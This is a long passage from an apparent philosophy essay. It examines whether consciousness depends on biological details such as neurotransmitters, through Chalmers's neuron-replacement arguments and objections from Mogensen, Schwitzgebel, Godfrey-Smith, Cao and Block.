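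Suppose Dave is looking at a red apple, and his duplicate would have a blue experience of it. The surgeon replaces Dave's brain in ten equal stages. If every stage changed the colour he experiences by less than the smallest difference a person can notice, the total change would be less than ten such differences, and red and blue are further apart than that. At least one stage must therefore make a noticeable difference. In a patient who has reached that stage, the surgeon installs the silicon circuit as a backup beside the neurons it duplicates, with a switch that determines which of the two drives the rest of the brain.

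Each time she flips the switch, the patient's experience of the apple changes from red to blue or back. He is looking straight at the apple but notices no change, because the rest of his brain gets the same signals either way. Chalmers first thought this even harder to accept than Joe's case, since the change is sudden, large and in the middle of the patient's attention. The switching argument also counts against absent qualia, because some stage on the way from vivid experience to none must again make a noticeable difference. According to Mogensen, Chalmers now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two.

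The switch can't rule out every difference between duplicates. Dark red could become a slightly darker red in ten steps too small to notice. A duplicate that ran a thousand times faster than a brain couldn't exchange circuits with one. Colours at the edge of vision might flip while the patient attended to the apple. Chalmers finds these possibilities arbitrary, and thinks the slight change of shade would hardly matter anyway.

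He adds that molecules in the brain change all the time, and that there is no selection pressure to keep their properties constant where these make no difference to function. If experience depended on such properties, our own colour experiences might be changing right now. We couldn't rule this out by saying that we would notice, since whether we would notice is what is in dispute.

This is a serious problem for the view that any molecular detail might matter to experience, but less serious for the view that only a few stable details do. A synapse that uses glutamate today will normally use it tomorrow, so an experience that depended on glutamate could be as steady as experience seems to be.

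### Right by luck

Another argument for the bridge premise needs no surgery. It compares how a person and her duplicate come to believe that they are conscious:

1. A person's belief that she is conscious comes from processes in her brain that respond only to its functional organisation.
2. Her duplicate has the same organisation, so it comes to the same belief in the same way.
3. If she is conscious and her duplicate isn't, then her belief is true and the duplicate's is false, although nothing in how they formed the beliefs explains the difference.
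4. In that case, her belief is true by luck.
5. People who believe that they are conscious are not merely lucky to be right.

It follows that if she is conscious, her duplicate is too. Suppose a clinic replaces the brains of 50 of its 100 patients overnight, and in the morning tells all of them what it did but not whose brains it replaced. Each patient asks herself whether she is conscious, and all 100 answer yes, by the same process and with the same confidence. If experience requires neurons, 50 of them are wrong, and the other 50 are right without having reasoned any better.

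Holden Karnofsky makes a similar argument about digital copies of people. *Digital people*, an essay on his views, calls it the argument from parity of reasoning. If he asked his copy whether it was conscious, it would say yes, even after someone proved to it that it was a simulation, and he would do the same in its place. The copy reasons just as he does from the same facts, so he asks what grounds he could have for rejecting its conclusion. *Digital people* accepts this argument for an accurate simulation of a whole brain, even if nobody could get from the brain to the simulation by swapping parts.

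An opponent will deny that the facts are the same, because Karnofsky has an experience as evidence and the copy doesn't. But on the opponent's view, this evidence doesn't affect what Karnofsky concludes, since the copy reaches the same conclusion without it.

A better objection concerns step 4. The float in a car's fuel gauge responds to the level of liquid in the tank, so it would read "full" if the tank were full of water. Drivers who trust the gauge aren't just lucky, though, because tanks nearly always hold petrol. Introspection might likewise respond only to organisation and still be reliable in humans, because human neurons with that organisation always produce experience.

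Defenders can answer that we know why tanks hold petrol, since a car with water in its tank stalls and its owner has the tank drained. Nothing comparable would keep our beliefs about consciousness accurate, because people without experience would get through life just as well and be just as sure that they had it. A law of nature might link experience to neurons, but it would still be luck that evolution had built us out of the one material the law applied to.

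An identity theorist has a different reply. If a headache is a certain kind of neural activity, and that activity causes the belief that one's head hurts, then the patient with neurons is right for a good reason, since her headache causes her belief. The silicon patient's belief has a different cause, just as one shopper may be looking at a lemon and another at a wax copy. Functionalists can appeal to Yablo's principle that a cause should include nothing its effect doesn't require. The belief would have followed whatever the brain was made of, so the organisation is a better candidate for its cause than the neurons.

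The argument also threatens Chalmers's own position. He grants that in a world with different laws, a being with our organisation might feel nothing but would still believe that it was conscious. If our organisation fully explains our belief that we are conscious, and experience is something further that a law of nature adds, then our belief also seems to be true only because our world happens to have that law. Illusionists, who hold that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion, use an argument of this form to conclude that the person has no more of it than her duplicate. So the argument supports treating the two alike, but whether we should conclude that both are conscious or that neither is depends on how sure we are that the person is conscious.

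### Mogensen's way out

The fading argument assumes that if Joe's experience isn't as vivid as Dave's, it must be fainter or absent. Mogensen describes another possibility, which relies on four assumptions:

1. Consciousness has vague boundaries, so it can be neither definitely true nor definitely false that someone is conscious.
2. Each experience is a particular pattern of activity across the brain, and a different experience is a different pattern.
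3. Replacing neurons with chips leaves the pattern as it was and changes only what it is made of.
4. The parts of the pattern are conscious only as parts of the whole.

Suppose that Dave's experience of the game is a certain pattern of brain activity. Joe's head contains the same pattern, but half of it runs in silicon, so it is unclear whether it still counts as *brain* activity, and therefore whether Joe has Dave's experience. But he definitely has no other experience, such as seeing pale pink, because no other pattern is present. Either he is having the full, vivid experience or none, and there is no fact about which.

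Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one speck at a time. At some point it will be indeterminate whether the object on the pedestal is a bronze statue of Aristotle, but it will never be a bronze statue of anyone else.

On this account, no definitely conscious person is wrong about what he is experiencing, and no single neuron definitely turns experience off. The second claim depends on a theory of vagueness on which a statement is true to the degree that acceptable definitions make it true. Suppose that acceptable definitions of "brain" require different minimum shares of living neurons, spread evenly from 30% to 70%. A patient with 60% of his neurons left has a brain according to three quarters of these definitions, so it is three-quarters true that he is having the experience. This degree of truth falls smoothly as the surgeon works. Each definition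 has a sharp cut-off, but the cut-offs differ, so it is never simply true that losing a particular neuron ended the experience.

The first assumption is controversial, since many philosophers, including Chalmers, find borderline consciousness hard to make sense of. Mogensen replies that evolution led from single cells to human beings in small steps, which makes a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life hard to believe. "Brain activity" is also clearly vague, so anyone who insists that consciousness has no borderline cases comes close to assuming that consciousness isn't brain activity.

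Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries which nobody can discover. If they are right, one neuron does make the difference between a brain and a non-brain, and Dave's vivid experience disappears when he loses that neuron. Mogensen tries to make this less shocking with an example. Someone repeatedly writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks", pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no mark. The writing fades, but the last legible sentence still describes the socks as bright yellow. Joe's experience might likewise go on representing bright red uniforms while the brain activity underlying it degrades. People mostly judge their experience by attending to what it represents, so Joe would not notice the change.

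The fourth assumption deals with a surgeon who starts with the neurons that handle vision. Once she has replaced all of those and no others, it would be natural to say that Joe hears the crowd but sees nothing, even though he insists that he can see. He would then be as badly mistaken as Chalmers's Joe. To avoid this, Mogensen has to deny that the hearing neurons can support experience by themselves. Their activity counts as conscious only if the whole pattern does, and it is still indeterminate whether the whole pattern does. Mogensen can still accept that people with damage to the visual cortex have ordinary hearing, because the whole pattern in their brains contains no visual information, whereas Joe's still does.

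This kind of holism has some support, and Chalmers accepts a version of it. The best-known scientific case against it comes from Victor Lamme's theory that activity in a small region at the back of the brain can by itself be a visual experience. But if Lamme is right, people may have experiences that introspection can't reach, which undermines the claim that makes Joe's case hard to believe. Mogensen concludes that Chalmers faces a problem whether he accepts holism or rejects it because of Lamme's theory, though Mogensen allows that there may be other reasons to reject it.

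In an earlier draft of the paper, Mogensen wrote that he was confident about vague boundaries, wavered on holism, and had "certainly not refuted" the fading argument. That assessment seems right. His position is consistent for someone who already thinks that consciousness is brain activity, but he gives everyone else little reason to adopt it.

Mogensen's reply can support the claim that consciousness requires some biology or other, but it does not by itself support the claim that consciousness requires glutamate. If every glutamate receptor in a brain were replaced with a different subtype that had the same effects, the result would still be a brain. So if experience is a pattern of brain activity, and "brain" means neural tissue in general, the replacement would not change the experience. Someone who thinks consciousness requires glutamate would have to include glutamate in the definition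 of the pattern, and would need a separate reason for doing so.

### Why trust Joe?

Eric Schwitzgebel raises a different objection in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025). He argues that introspection should fail in exactly this sort of case, because the chips perfectly copy whatever signals it normally uses. For example, visual experience might arise at the back of the brain, while a system at the front forms judgements about it from the signals it receives. If a surgeon changed the back in a way that altered the experience but not the signals, the front would still make the same judgements. Because the setup guarantees that the patient will report no change, the report is not evidence that the experience stayed the same.

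His earlier post, *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), argues that the argument is meant to convince people who doubt that a silicon duplicate is conscious. These people already refuse to believe Robot when it says it is conscious, even though Robot says everything that Dave says. Joe says the same things for the same functional reasons, and half of his brain is silicon too. To persuade these people, a defender of the argument needs to show why Joe's reports about his own experience are more trustworthy than Robot's.

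Chalmers can reply that Joe's advantage over Robot is consciousness. If the doubters are right, Robot may be wrong about its experiences because it has none, but Joe does have experiences, and rational beings with experiences are generally good judges of them. Schwitzgebel can answer that all the evidence for this generalisation comes from people with ordinary brains. In those brains, whatever produces experience has never been separated from whatever produces judgements about it in the way that the doubters think it would be in Joe.

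The generalisation may not hold even for ordinary people. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that we make gross mistakes about our current experience even when we reflect at length in favourable conditions. For example, people disagree about whether they feel their feet in their shoes all the time or only when they think about them. If both sides are describing the same kind of experience, one side is badly wrong about how rich it is.

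But Joe is wrong about much simpler things. Schwitzgebel himself accepts that introspection can reliably tell us whether we have an intense headache or a bright red shape near the centre of our vision, and Joe gets exactly those judgements wrong. So mistakes about shoes make Joe only slightly more plausible. The objection that the chips would fool any introspective system is stronger, because it applies to headaches as much as to shoes.

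Patients with Anton syndrome also make mistakes as large as Joe's. Brain damage has left them blind, but they insist that they can see. Chalmers says their belief-forming mechanisms are impaired but Joe's are not, since Joe works exactly as Dave does. Mogensen reports Block's reply that a man whose introspection misfires completely is impaired in an obvious sense. Calling Joe healthy because he has the same organisation as Dave assumes that only organisation matters. Mogensen thinks this is a real weakness in the argument, though he wouldn't be surprised if somebody repaired it.

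The dancing case meets a similar objection, because people often miss large changes in what they see. In one kind of experiment, a stranger replaces the person they are talking to during a brief interruption, and they often carry on talking without noticing. Defenders can reply that these people would have noticed the change if they had been looking for it, whereas the patient with the switch in his brain would not notice the change however carefully he looked.

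Defenders can also point out that Chalmers never claimed his argument was a proof. He says that his opponents can accept Joe or the dancing apple if they are willing to give up the assumption that a rational, attentive person can notice a large change in her own experience. The thought experiments do show that accepting these cases requires giving up that assumption. But people who already think that experience depends on biology should expect introspection to fail when a surgeon replaces the biology with a perfect mimic, so for them this is a small concession.

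### Which details the argument covers

The fading argument depends on Joe's reports staying the same, which they do because every chip does exactly what its neuron did. If the chips worked slightly differently, Joe's judgements might change along with his experience. He might say, correctly, that the uniforms looked a little dull. That is not hard to believe, so the argument gives no reason to rule it out. The argument from luck also fails in this case, because the two patients would no longer have formed their beliefs in the same way.

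Like the second set of chips, many real differences in brain chemistry affect when cells fire. Two brains whose synapses differ in release probability don't have the same fine-grained functional organization, and neither do a volunteer on LSD and her sober self. Organizational invariance therefore doesn't imply anything about whether experience differs in either pair.

Chalmers allows that the relevant grain may be coarser than single neurons, as long as a description of the brain at that grain still determines everything the person is disposed to do. A chip could then replace a whole cluster of cells without reproducing each cell's spikes. But the description would have to determine what the person would say and do with a fever, after a sleepless night or on ketamine, as well as in ordinary conditions. No thought experiment can settle whether a description that leaves out ion channels could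 do this.

The argument therefore supports leaving a synapse's chemistry out of a theory of consciousness only if the theory still includes the chemistry's function. A theory that describes the brain by the average firing rate of each region leaves out much of that function too, so its defenders need independent evidence that the functions it omits don't affect experience.

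## Can biological detail be separated from function?

The replacement argument relies on chips that do exactly what neurons do and differ only in their material. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, argues that the idea of such a chip doesn't really make sense. "What a neuron does" could mean how often it fires, the millisecond at which it fires, or how every ion crosses its membrane. A silicon part might match a neuron's firing rate, and perhaps the timing of its spikes, but on a detailed enough description it will differ slightly from the neuron. If so, a surgeon can't change a brain's biology and keep its function exactly the same, and the insensitivity premise seems to describe a situation that never arises.

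### Almost the same

Godfrey-Smith's main example is timing. Microsoft Word runs on slow computers as well as fast ones, and functionalists who modelled the mind on a machine table tended to treat speed as similarly unimportant to function. Block's Coke machine, for example, goes through the same states whether it takes a second or a minute to deliver the can. But in a brain, a delay can change the result, since whether a cell fires may depend on whether two signals arrive together.

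A duplicate therefore has to get the timing right, but it is hard to say how exact the timing must be. A chip that responds a tenth of a millisecond late, or lets through a few more ions, differs slightly from the neuron it replaced. Godfrey-Smith concludes that functional similarity comes in degrees and that there is no perfect functional duplicate. Similarity in behaviour also comes in degrees. For example, someone who lifts her arm twice may lift it a millimetre higher the second time.

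He thinks this undermines the replacement argument. As the surgeon works, small differences will build up inside the patient and in the patient's behavior, so there is no reason to believe that the patient's experience stays the same. It could change "first a little, then a lot".

This is a good objection to the claim that the patient's behaviour would stay exactly the same, but the argument may not need that claim. Joe, the half-replaced patient, is hard to believe in because he insists that the uniforms are bright red when he sees pale pink. He would be just as wrong if he said so three milliseconds later. For his experience to fade without this mistake, his judgements about colour would have to change too, so that he began to say that the uniforms looked dull. Godfrey-Smith gives a reason to expect some change in Joe's behaviour, but no reason to expect it in those judgements in particular.

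Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, adds that tiny differences in the brain are differences in experience too. If the process underlying an experience lasts another millisecond, the experience lasts longer, even if the person can't tell. A functionalist can accept this, because a toothache that lasts a millisecond longer is still a toothache. She only has to replace a claim about identical systems with one about similar systems. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, already defines functionalism this way, as the view that systems with similar organisation have correspondingly similar mental properties. On this view, a patient whose chips ran slightly late would have almost the same toothache as before.

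Two systems can be similar in one respect and very different in another. A chip could match the timing of a neuron's spikes to the microsecond but lack anything like the slow voltage changes between them. Whether the chip is a near duplicate of the neuron or a poor one depends on how much those voltage changes matter.

### Waves below the threshold

The voltage across a neuron's membrane can rise and fall rhythmically without getting high enough to set off a spike. When many cells do this together, electrodes can detect the result as brain waves. On Godfrey-Smith's account, which draws on Bruno van Swinderen's research on flies, these waves make cells more or less ready to fire, and the cells' spikes in turn affect the waves. A slight delay in when a neuron fires changes which group of cells it acts with.

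Some of the evidence comes from experiments on attention. Van Swinderen and Greenspan moved a shape through a fly's field of view and recorded two responses in its brain, a slow wave and a faster one of 20 to 30 cycles per second. Associating the shape with a reward changed the fast response but not the slow one. When the fly was in a sleep-like state, the fast response became much weaker while the slow one did not.

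In a later experiment, Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one, flickering at different rates. A fly's brain activity follows the flicker of the object it is attending to, so the researchers could tell which object had the fly's attention. Flies usually prefer large objects. When the researchers used light to switch on a reward circuit while the small object was present, the flies became more likely to attend to it, and the brain's own fast waves synchronized with its flicker.

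Godfrey-Smith conjectures that this combination of cell-to-cell signals and large-scale waves is central to experience. The fly experiments link the waves to attention, but they don't show that the waves do anything except change which cells fire and when. If that is all they do, a description of every spike already includes their effects.

Godfrey-Smith also mentions an objection from Block. Electric lights constantly expose people to flicker, which might disturb the brain's rhythms. If those rhythms mattered a lot to experience, Block would expect the effects to be more obvious than they seem to be. Godfrey-Smith replies only that this is a good question.

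The waves could matter to consciousness even if the chemistry behind them doesn't. An engineer can specify a wave's frequency, strength and timing without mentioning sodium or any particular ion channel. Godfrey-Smith accepts that an artificial system could perhaps be conscious without being alive or using the same materials as a brain, but he thinks it would need large-scale electrical patterns of its own. In his view, a computer that only represented such a pattern, by storing and updating the voltage at each point as a number, would not be enough, because consciousness requires a physical process that has the pattern.

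Chalmers argues in *The Conscious Mind* that a simulation of something is the real thing only if being that thing depends on organisation alone. A simulated hurricane isn't a hurricane, because being a hurricane depends partly on speed, shape and material, but a simulation of a system with a causal loop does contain a causal loop. Chalmers concludes from the replacement arguments that experience depends on organisation alone, while Godfrey-Smith in effect holds that experience, like a hurricane, depends on more than that. The distinction between representing a wave and having one therefore can't settle the dispute, since each side applies it according to what it already thinks about experience.

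### What it takes to do a neuron's job

Godfrey-Smith credits much of his thinking to Rosa Cao, who objected to the idea that biological details are irrelevant. Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that a brain's functions tightly constrain what could perform them. She thinks this makes Putnam's bet on multiple realization much less promising than it first seemed.

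A real neuron does much more than take in signals and either fire or not, which is how philosophers usually describe its job. Nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through brain tissue without synapses, can change how easily a neuron fires. Neurons also interact with astrocytes, which in fruit flies directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. A neuron's own activity changes how it will respond next time, and Cao suggests counting these changes among its outputs. Sometimes a single branch releases transmitter without involving the cell body or the axon, so the whole neuron may not be the right unit to replace.

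Each of these abilities rules out some possible substitutes. A chip can easily copy a spike, but the replacement also has to detect a gas, respond to astrocytes, remodel itself with use and do all this fast enough to keep up with a moving body. The more of these things it can do, the more it will have to resemble a neuron. Cao compares this with the brain's colour. Being greyish-pink isn't one of the brain's functions, but probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does. If so, a green duplicate of the brain is impossible, even though being green wouldn't itself stop a brain from working.

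Cao's claim is compatible with the conclusion of the argument from insensitivity. She says she is asking whether anything else could have a brain's functional organisation, not whether something that had it would be conscious. If she is right, chemistry may still make no difference to experience when the organisation stays the same, but this would apply to very few cases. Her doubts concern whole minds in ordinary life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about other realizers of narrow abilities under restricted conditions, because far fewer functions matter there.

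Chalmers has a partial answer to Cao. Neighbouring chips in his thought experiment exchange digital signals, so they could send each other a number representing the local concentration of nitric oxide instead of using the gas itself. But Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. A simulation that ran slower than the body would get the timing wrong, and she suggests that some simulations may be physically impossible in the time and space available.

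But whether the chips need to simulate proteins depends on what counts as the neuron's output. If the neuron's function is to release a certain number of nitric oxide molecules, a silicon network can't do it, however fast it runs. If its function is to make the cells around it somewhat easier to excite, a rough estimate of the nitric oxide concentration might be enough. The definition of the output therefore determines whether the molecules are necessary or irrelevant.

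### Function all the way down

Fine-grained functionalism is the view that consciousness depends on what a system does, described in much more detail than functionalists usually give. On this view, a system's material matters because only certain materials can do those things. A brain would need something like its actual chemistry to do what it does, just as a violin needs something like its actual wood to sound the way it does.

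*Minds, machines, and molecules* (2020) describes an earlier version of Godfrey-Smith's view, on which sentience depends on the scale, context and randomness of the activity inside living things. It then argues that some machines already have these features, namely molecular devices such as Brownian computers, which compute using the random motion of molecules. So fine-grained functionalism may exclude today's computers without excluding machines in general. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith tried to explain how subjective experience could arise from thinking that is bound up with a living metabolism. Rosenberg's *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?* (2018) argues that this attempt fails, largely because of how metabolism works and divides into modules.

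Fine-grained functionalism is easy to confuse with the view that biology matters apart from what it does. Pelczar distinguishes the two by comparing Cao with Block. Block holds that biology contributes something non-functional to consciousness, while Cao holds that biology is necessary only because nothing else can make the same functional contribution. A perfect functional duplicate made of silicon would be a counterexample to Cao's claim that only biology can make this contribution, but Block could still doubt that the duplicate was conscious.

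Godfrey-Smith is harder to classify. Pelczar cites him and Block as defenders of the view that only organisms have minds like ours, but notes that Godfrey-Smith doesn't fully commit to it. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, contrasts him with Searle, who holds that a computer could match a conscious animal's broad abilities and still feel nothing because of its material. The classifications differ partly because Godfrey-Smith doesn't accept a sharp line between function and material. Whether a voltage wave counts as something the brain does or as a fact about its hardware depends on whether the description of the brain's function includes it.

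### How much detail a theory can leave out

Anyone who uses the argument from insensitivity has to choose a grain. The table lists four options, from the coarsest to the finest.

| What the description includes | What a theory can then leave out | What its defenders still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| How motor neurons respond to sensory neurons | Everything in between | That the wiring inside makes no difference to experience |
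| The average activity of each brain region | Individual cells and their chemistry | That it makes no difference which cells in a region fire, or exactly when |
| Every neuron's spikes | Chemistry and voltage waves, except for their effects on spikes | That nothing below the spikes matters in any other way |
| Spikes, voltage waves, diffusing signals and how each cell changes with use | Which molecules do these jobs | That swapping the molecules would not change experience |

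The insensitivity premise is close to trivial under the finest description, and it would be empty if that description also listed every ion, because nothing would be left to change. But even without the ions, the finest description leaves out very little, and it would still have to include every release probability from the synapse calculation.

A coarse description leaves out far more biological detail, but it might make the premise false. Two brains with the same average activity in every region could have different cells firing within those regions, and so produce different thoughts. A coarse description therefore needs experimental support for each function, as in the work on crabs and flies.

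The argument misleads when someone defends the premise at a fine level of detail and then draws the conclusion at a coarse one. A perfect copy of every neuron would plausibly preserve a toothache, but this gives no support to a theory framed only in terms of the flow of information between brain regions.

### Hunger in people and octopuses

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997; fuller version 1999), Bechtel and Mundale accuse defenders of multiple realization of using a coarse grain to describe mental states and a fine grain to describe brains. Putnam, for example, thought that a human and an octopus could both be hungry although their brains were in different physical states. Bechtel and Mundale reply that humans and octopuses eat different foods and look for them in different ways, so on a fine description their hunger differs too. If we describe their hunger coarsely enough for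 it to be the same, we should describe their brains coarsely as well, and we may find that these are also alike.

Bechtel and Mundale argue that neuroscientists already describe brains in this way. Early in the twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas. He studied 55 species and used the same numbers for matching areas in other mammals. Much of what researchers believe about human vision comes from macaques. Brain imaging researchers average the scans of many people, and Bechtel and Mundale think this would not produce clear results unless different brains did the same task in much the same places.

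*Neuroscience and multiple realization* (2009) disputes the claim that brain mapping counts against multiple realization. A blog post, *What is "the grain problem"?*, questions the idea of grain itself. Its author can easily list psychological abilities of finer and finer grain, such as vision, colour vision, trichromatic vision and normal trichromatic vision, but can't see what the corresponding list for biology would be. Without a common scale, nobody can check whether a description of hunger has the same grain as a description of a brain.

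Even if Bechtel and Mundale are right, their objection weakens the insensitivity premise less than it weakens Putnam's argument. When a neuroscientist says that a monkey and a person are using the same visual area, she ignores many differences between their receptors. If seeing is activity in that area, a form of identity theory is true, but most of the chemistry is still irrelevant. A coarse identity theory and a coarse functionalism can leave out many of the same details.

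The charge is more serious when it concerns descriptions of experience. Suppose two people with different receptors both say they are in pain. "In pain" is a very coarse description, and one of them may feel a dull ache while the other feels a sharp one, so their matching reports don't show that chemistry makes no difference. A fair test of insensitivity has to describe the experience at least as finely as the people can.

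### Noise

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers replies to the claim that no duplicate could be good enough. He considers the worry that, because brain processes are continuous while computers work in discrete steps, a tiny rounding error might grow into a large difference in behaviour. He answers that for duplicating our cognitive capacities, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing," because brains are noisy and no process in a noisy system can depend on unlimited precision. If random fluctuations drown out any detail finer than one part in 10¹⁰, a simulation accurate to one part in 10²⁰ would be as precise as the brain could ever use. The simulation might still behave differently from the brain on a particular occasion, but only in ways that the brain itself might have behaved if the noise had been slightly different.

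When Chalmers raised this passage at a talk in 2023, Godfrey-Smith replied that it covers only one operation at a time. Neurons change through their normal activity and don't respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice. The rules a duplicate is supposed to copy are therefore always changing, and the effects of these changes build up over time.

Errors can build up even if every step is within the brain's normal range. Suppose a mental task takes 100 consecutive steps. In the brain, each step takes 10 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, and the variations are independent. The whole task then takes 1,000 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A duplicate that takes 10.9 milliseconds for every step is within the normal range at each one, but it takes 1,090 milliseconds to finish. This is nine standard deviations slower than the brain's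 average, so in practice the brain would never take that long.

Chalmers can avoid this error because he allows the simulation to copy the noise process as well. A duplicate with the right average and variation at each step would finish in about 1,000 milliseconds, as the brain does. It could also copy the rules by which neurons change, if someone knew them. His reply therefore counts against the claim that every small difference disqualifies a duplicate, but it still requires a very detailed model of a brain, with the right averages, randomness and kind of learning.

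The amount of noise also matters, and it may be much larger than one part in ten billion, which was only an illustration. If a synapse fails at random half the time, no circuit can rely on it to work on any given occasion, and a modeller doesn't need to predict each failure. The noisier the components are, the less precisely a model has to describe them. However, cells that act together can average out some of their noise, so the brain as a whole may depend on details that noise would hide in a single cell.

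Chalmers makes this reply about cognitive capacities, so it supports the insensitivity premise and not the bridge premise.

### Who chooses the grain?

Chalmers proposes using whatever grain is fine enough to determine a person's behavioural dispositions. But this leaves a similar problem, because behaviour can also be described at different grains. If behaviour includes the exact height to which someone lifts her arm, the description of her brain may have to be extremely fine. A much coarser description might be enough if behaviour includes only what she would say and choose.

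Bechtel and Mundale think the right grain depends on why we are making the comparison. This is sensible advice for scientists. A zoologist who wants to know whether two species both look for food when short of energy can call both hungry, while one who studies how they find it needs finer categories. But whether an octopus is in pain presumably doesn't depend on why anyone wants to know.

Pelczar chooses the coarsest grain in the table. On his view, mental properties depend only on the activity of the brain's sensory and motor neurons and on how the motor neurons respond to the sensory ones. He accepts that this implies Blockhead has a mind. Blockhead is an imaginary body run by a computer with a vast set of spreadsheets. At each moment, the computer looks up the current sensory input, finds the motor response listed beside it, and moves to the sheet that the same row specifies. The sheets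 happen to make the body behave exactly as yours would. Pelczar notes that building Blockhead would take more resources than the universe contains. Cao cites this kind of impossibility as a reason to deny that Blockhead has the right functional organisation.

Pelczar supports his choice with an evolutionary argument that internal wiring matters to natural selection mostly through its effects on behaviour. But he offers this as an argument about beliefs, desires and intelligence. For consciousness he relies on a version of Chalmers's switching argument, which assumes that people would notice a large change in their own experience. His theory also still faces the problem of timing, because it refers to how the motor neurons will respond "at the next moment", which requires a decision about how long a moment is.

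Evidence can settle part of the question. Researchers could start with a coarse description of the brain and look for two occasions when people fit it equally well but report different experiences. If they find such a pair, the description needs more detail. The dreams that patients report after ketamine could provide a case, if their brains proved as stable as those of patients on propofol, neither more nor less. Both sides can accept this procedure, since neither doubts that ordinary people's reports are evidence about their experience.

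Researchers who do the reverse, removing a detail from the description because no report ever varies with it, are assuming the bridge premise that what makes no difference to reports makes no difference to experience. Godfrey-Smith rejects this premise, saying that an experience can last a millisecond longer without anyone being able to tell. So we can use reports to show that a theory of consciousness leaves out too much, but not that it includes too much unless we already accept the bridge premise.

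The two sides might still agree to leave out details that fluctuate at random, such as the exact number of ions in a cell, since few people want to say that a toothache changes with each fluctuation. But that agreement would not cover stable details, such as which transmitter a synapse uses.

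## Could a biological detail matter without changing what the brain does?

Philosophers usually deny the bridge premise if they think that a stable detail, such as which transmitter a synapse uses, could matter to experience in its own right. They think two systems could have the same thoughts, reports and behavior, yet differ in what they feel or whether they feel anything. Block contrasted biology with computation in a 1997 paper and returned to the subject in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025).

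Block's doubts about the premise rest partly on a distinction between access and feeling, which he explained to the physicist Sean Carroll in a podcast interview in January 2026. Information is "access conscious" if it is available throughout the mind for deciding, solving problems and reporting. Someone with a toothache has access to the fact that a tooth is damaged, so she can tell the dentist, and she also feels the ache. Block thinks a simple animal could feel something with very little cognition to make use of it, and a machine could have all the access and feel nothing. Thought, report, judgement and behaviour all belong to access, so if access and feeling can each exist without the other, a change that affects none of these four might still alter the feeling.

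### Tomatoes that look like grass

Block's most concrete example, which he credits to the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin, comes from colour vision. People tell red from green mainly by using two kinds of cone cell in the eye, each of which normally has its own pigment. In one common form of colour blindness, both kinds contain the pigment that belongs in the green-sensitive cones, and in another form both contain the pigment that belongs in the red-sensitive cones. Someone who inherited both conditions would have the two pigments swapped. On certain assumptions about how the cones connect to the rest of the visual system, tomatoes would look to him the way grass looks to other people. He would have learned to call tomatoes "red" like everyone else, so neither he nor his friends would suspect anything.

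Block says geneticists' figures imply that some people have swapped cone pigments, but that nobody can test the assumptions about wiring. One of these assumptions is that a cone has an identity apart from its pigment. If a cone counts as red-sensitive only because of its pigment, then pigments can't be swapped between types of cone.

If these people do have inverted experiences, the bridge premise is false as it stands, because the pigments change the experience without changing what anyone says or does. But when these people look at a tomato, the neurons behind their cones would fire as other people's do when they look at grass, so a functionalist who describes the brain neuron by neuron would expect the experience to differ. She can limit the bridge premise to changes that preserve this internal organisation, which are the only changes the argument's conclusion covers. To refute the restricted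 premise, Block needs a biological detail that affects experience even when every neuron does the same thing.

### Roles and mechanisms

Block looks for such a detail in the mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations. Electronic circuits, electrical relays, and gears and pulleys can all add two numbers, so they realize the same computational role in different ways. Block calls their mechanisms subcomputational because they lie below the level at which the systems are the same. He thinks differences between such mechanisms might matter to consciousness, though nobody thinks they matter to adding.

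If a machine carries out the computations involved in reasoning, there is a good case that it reasons. Freezing is more like Chalmers's hurricane, because simulating it on a computer doesn't turn any liquid solid. Block thinks nobody knows whether consciousness is like reasoning or like freezing. Even if a computer could calculate every function a brain calculates, that would not settle whether calculating them is enough for experience.

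Block does not think the material itself matters. Neurons work by moving calcium, potassium and chloride ions, and he told Carroll that a brain might use other ions, or even some arrangement in silicon, as long as the mechanism was similar. His view therefore gives little support to the idea that glutamate in particular matters to experience. If a different transmitter crossed the synapse and acted on the next cell by a similar mechanism, Block would have no obvious reason to expect the experience to change. He does doubt that a chip could replace the whole electrochemical process with arithmetic and preserve the experience.

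A blog review of Block's paper, *Does consciousness require biology?*, objects that every realizer also has a role at a lower level. The release of transmitter realizes communication between cells, but it also consists of smaller events that cause one another in a definite pattern. According to the review, Block answers that there must eventually be a level that is not computational, unless the universe is made of information. That may be true of physics, but it doesn't show which level matters to consciousness. And because Block cares about mechanisms and not materials, a sufficiently detailed functional description could include his mechanism too. His dispute with the functionalist is then mostly about whether a system that only calculates the mechanism's effects lacks anything that experience needs.

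The main objection in the review is "Where's the mechanism?", which is also how the review describes the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's reaction. Block has a candidate mechanism, but he accepts that explaining why biology would be crucial still needs a breakthrough.

### Comb jellies and sponges

Block's candidate is the combination of electrical signals within cells and chemical signals between them, as found in nervous systems like ours. Early theories held that signals also crossed the synapse electrically, which would seem the simpler design. Block calls his suggestion that the chemistry led to consciousness "really just a speculation", and supports it with a comparison between animals.

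Comb jellies are transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs. During at least one stage of their lives, their nervous system is entirely electrical except where it meets the sense organs and muscles. Block told Carroll that this design was an evolutionary dead end, whereas the electrochemical one led to much more complex animals, including humans. Sponges, which have no nervous system, were long thought to be the first animals to branch off from the rest. In 2023, evidence from chromosomes suggested that comb jellies had branched off earlier. If so, comb jellies might have evolved their nerves separately from other animals. But Block had heard of newer evidence against this and described the matter as unsettled.

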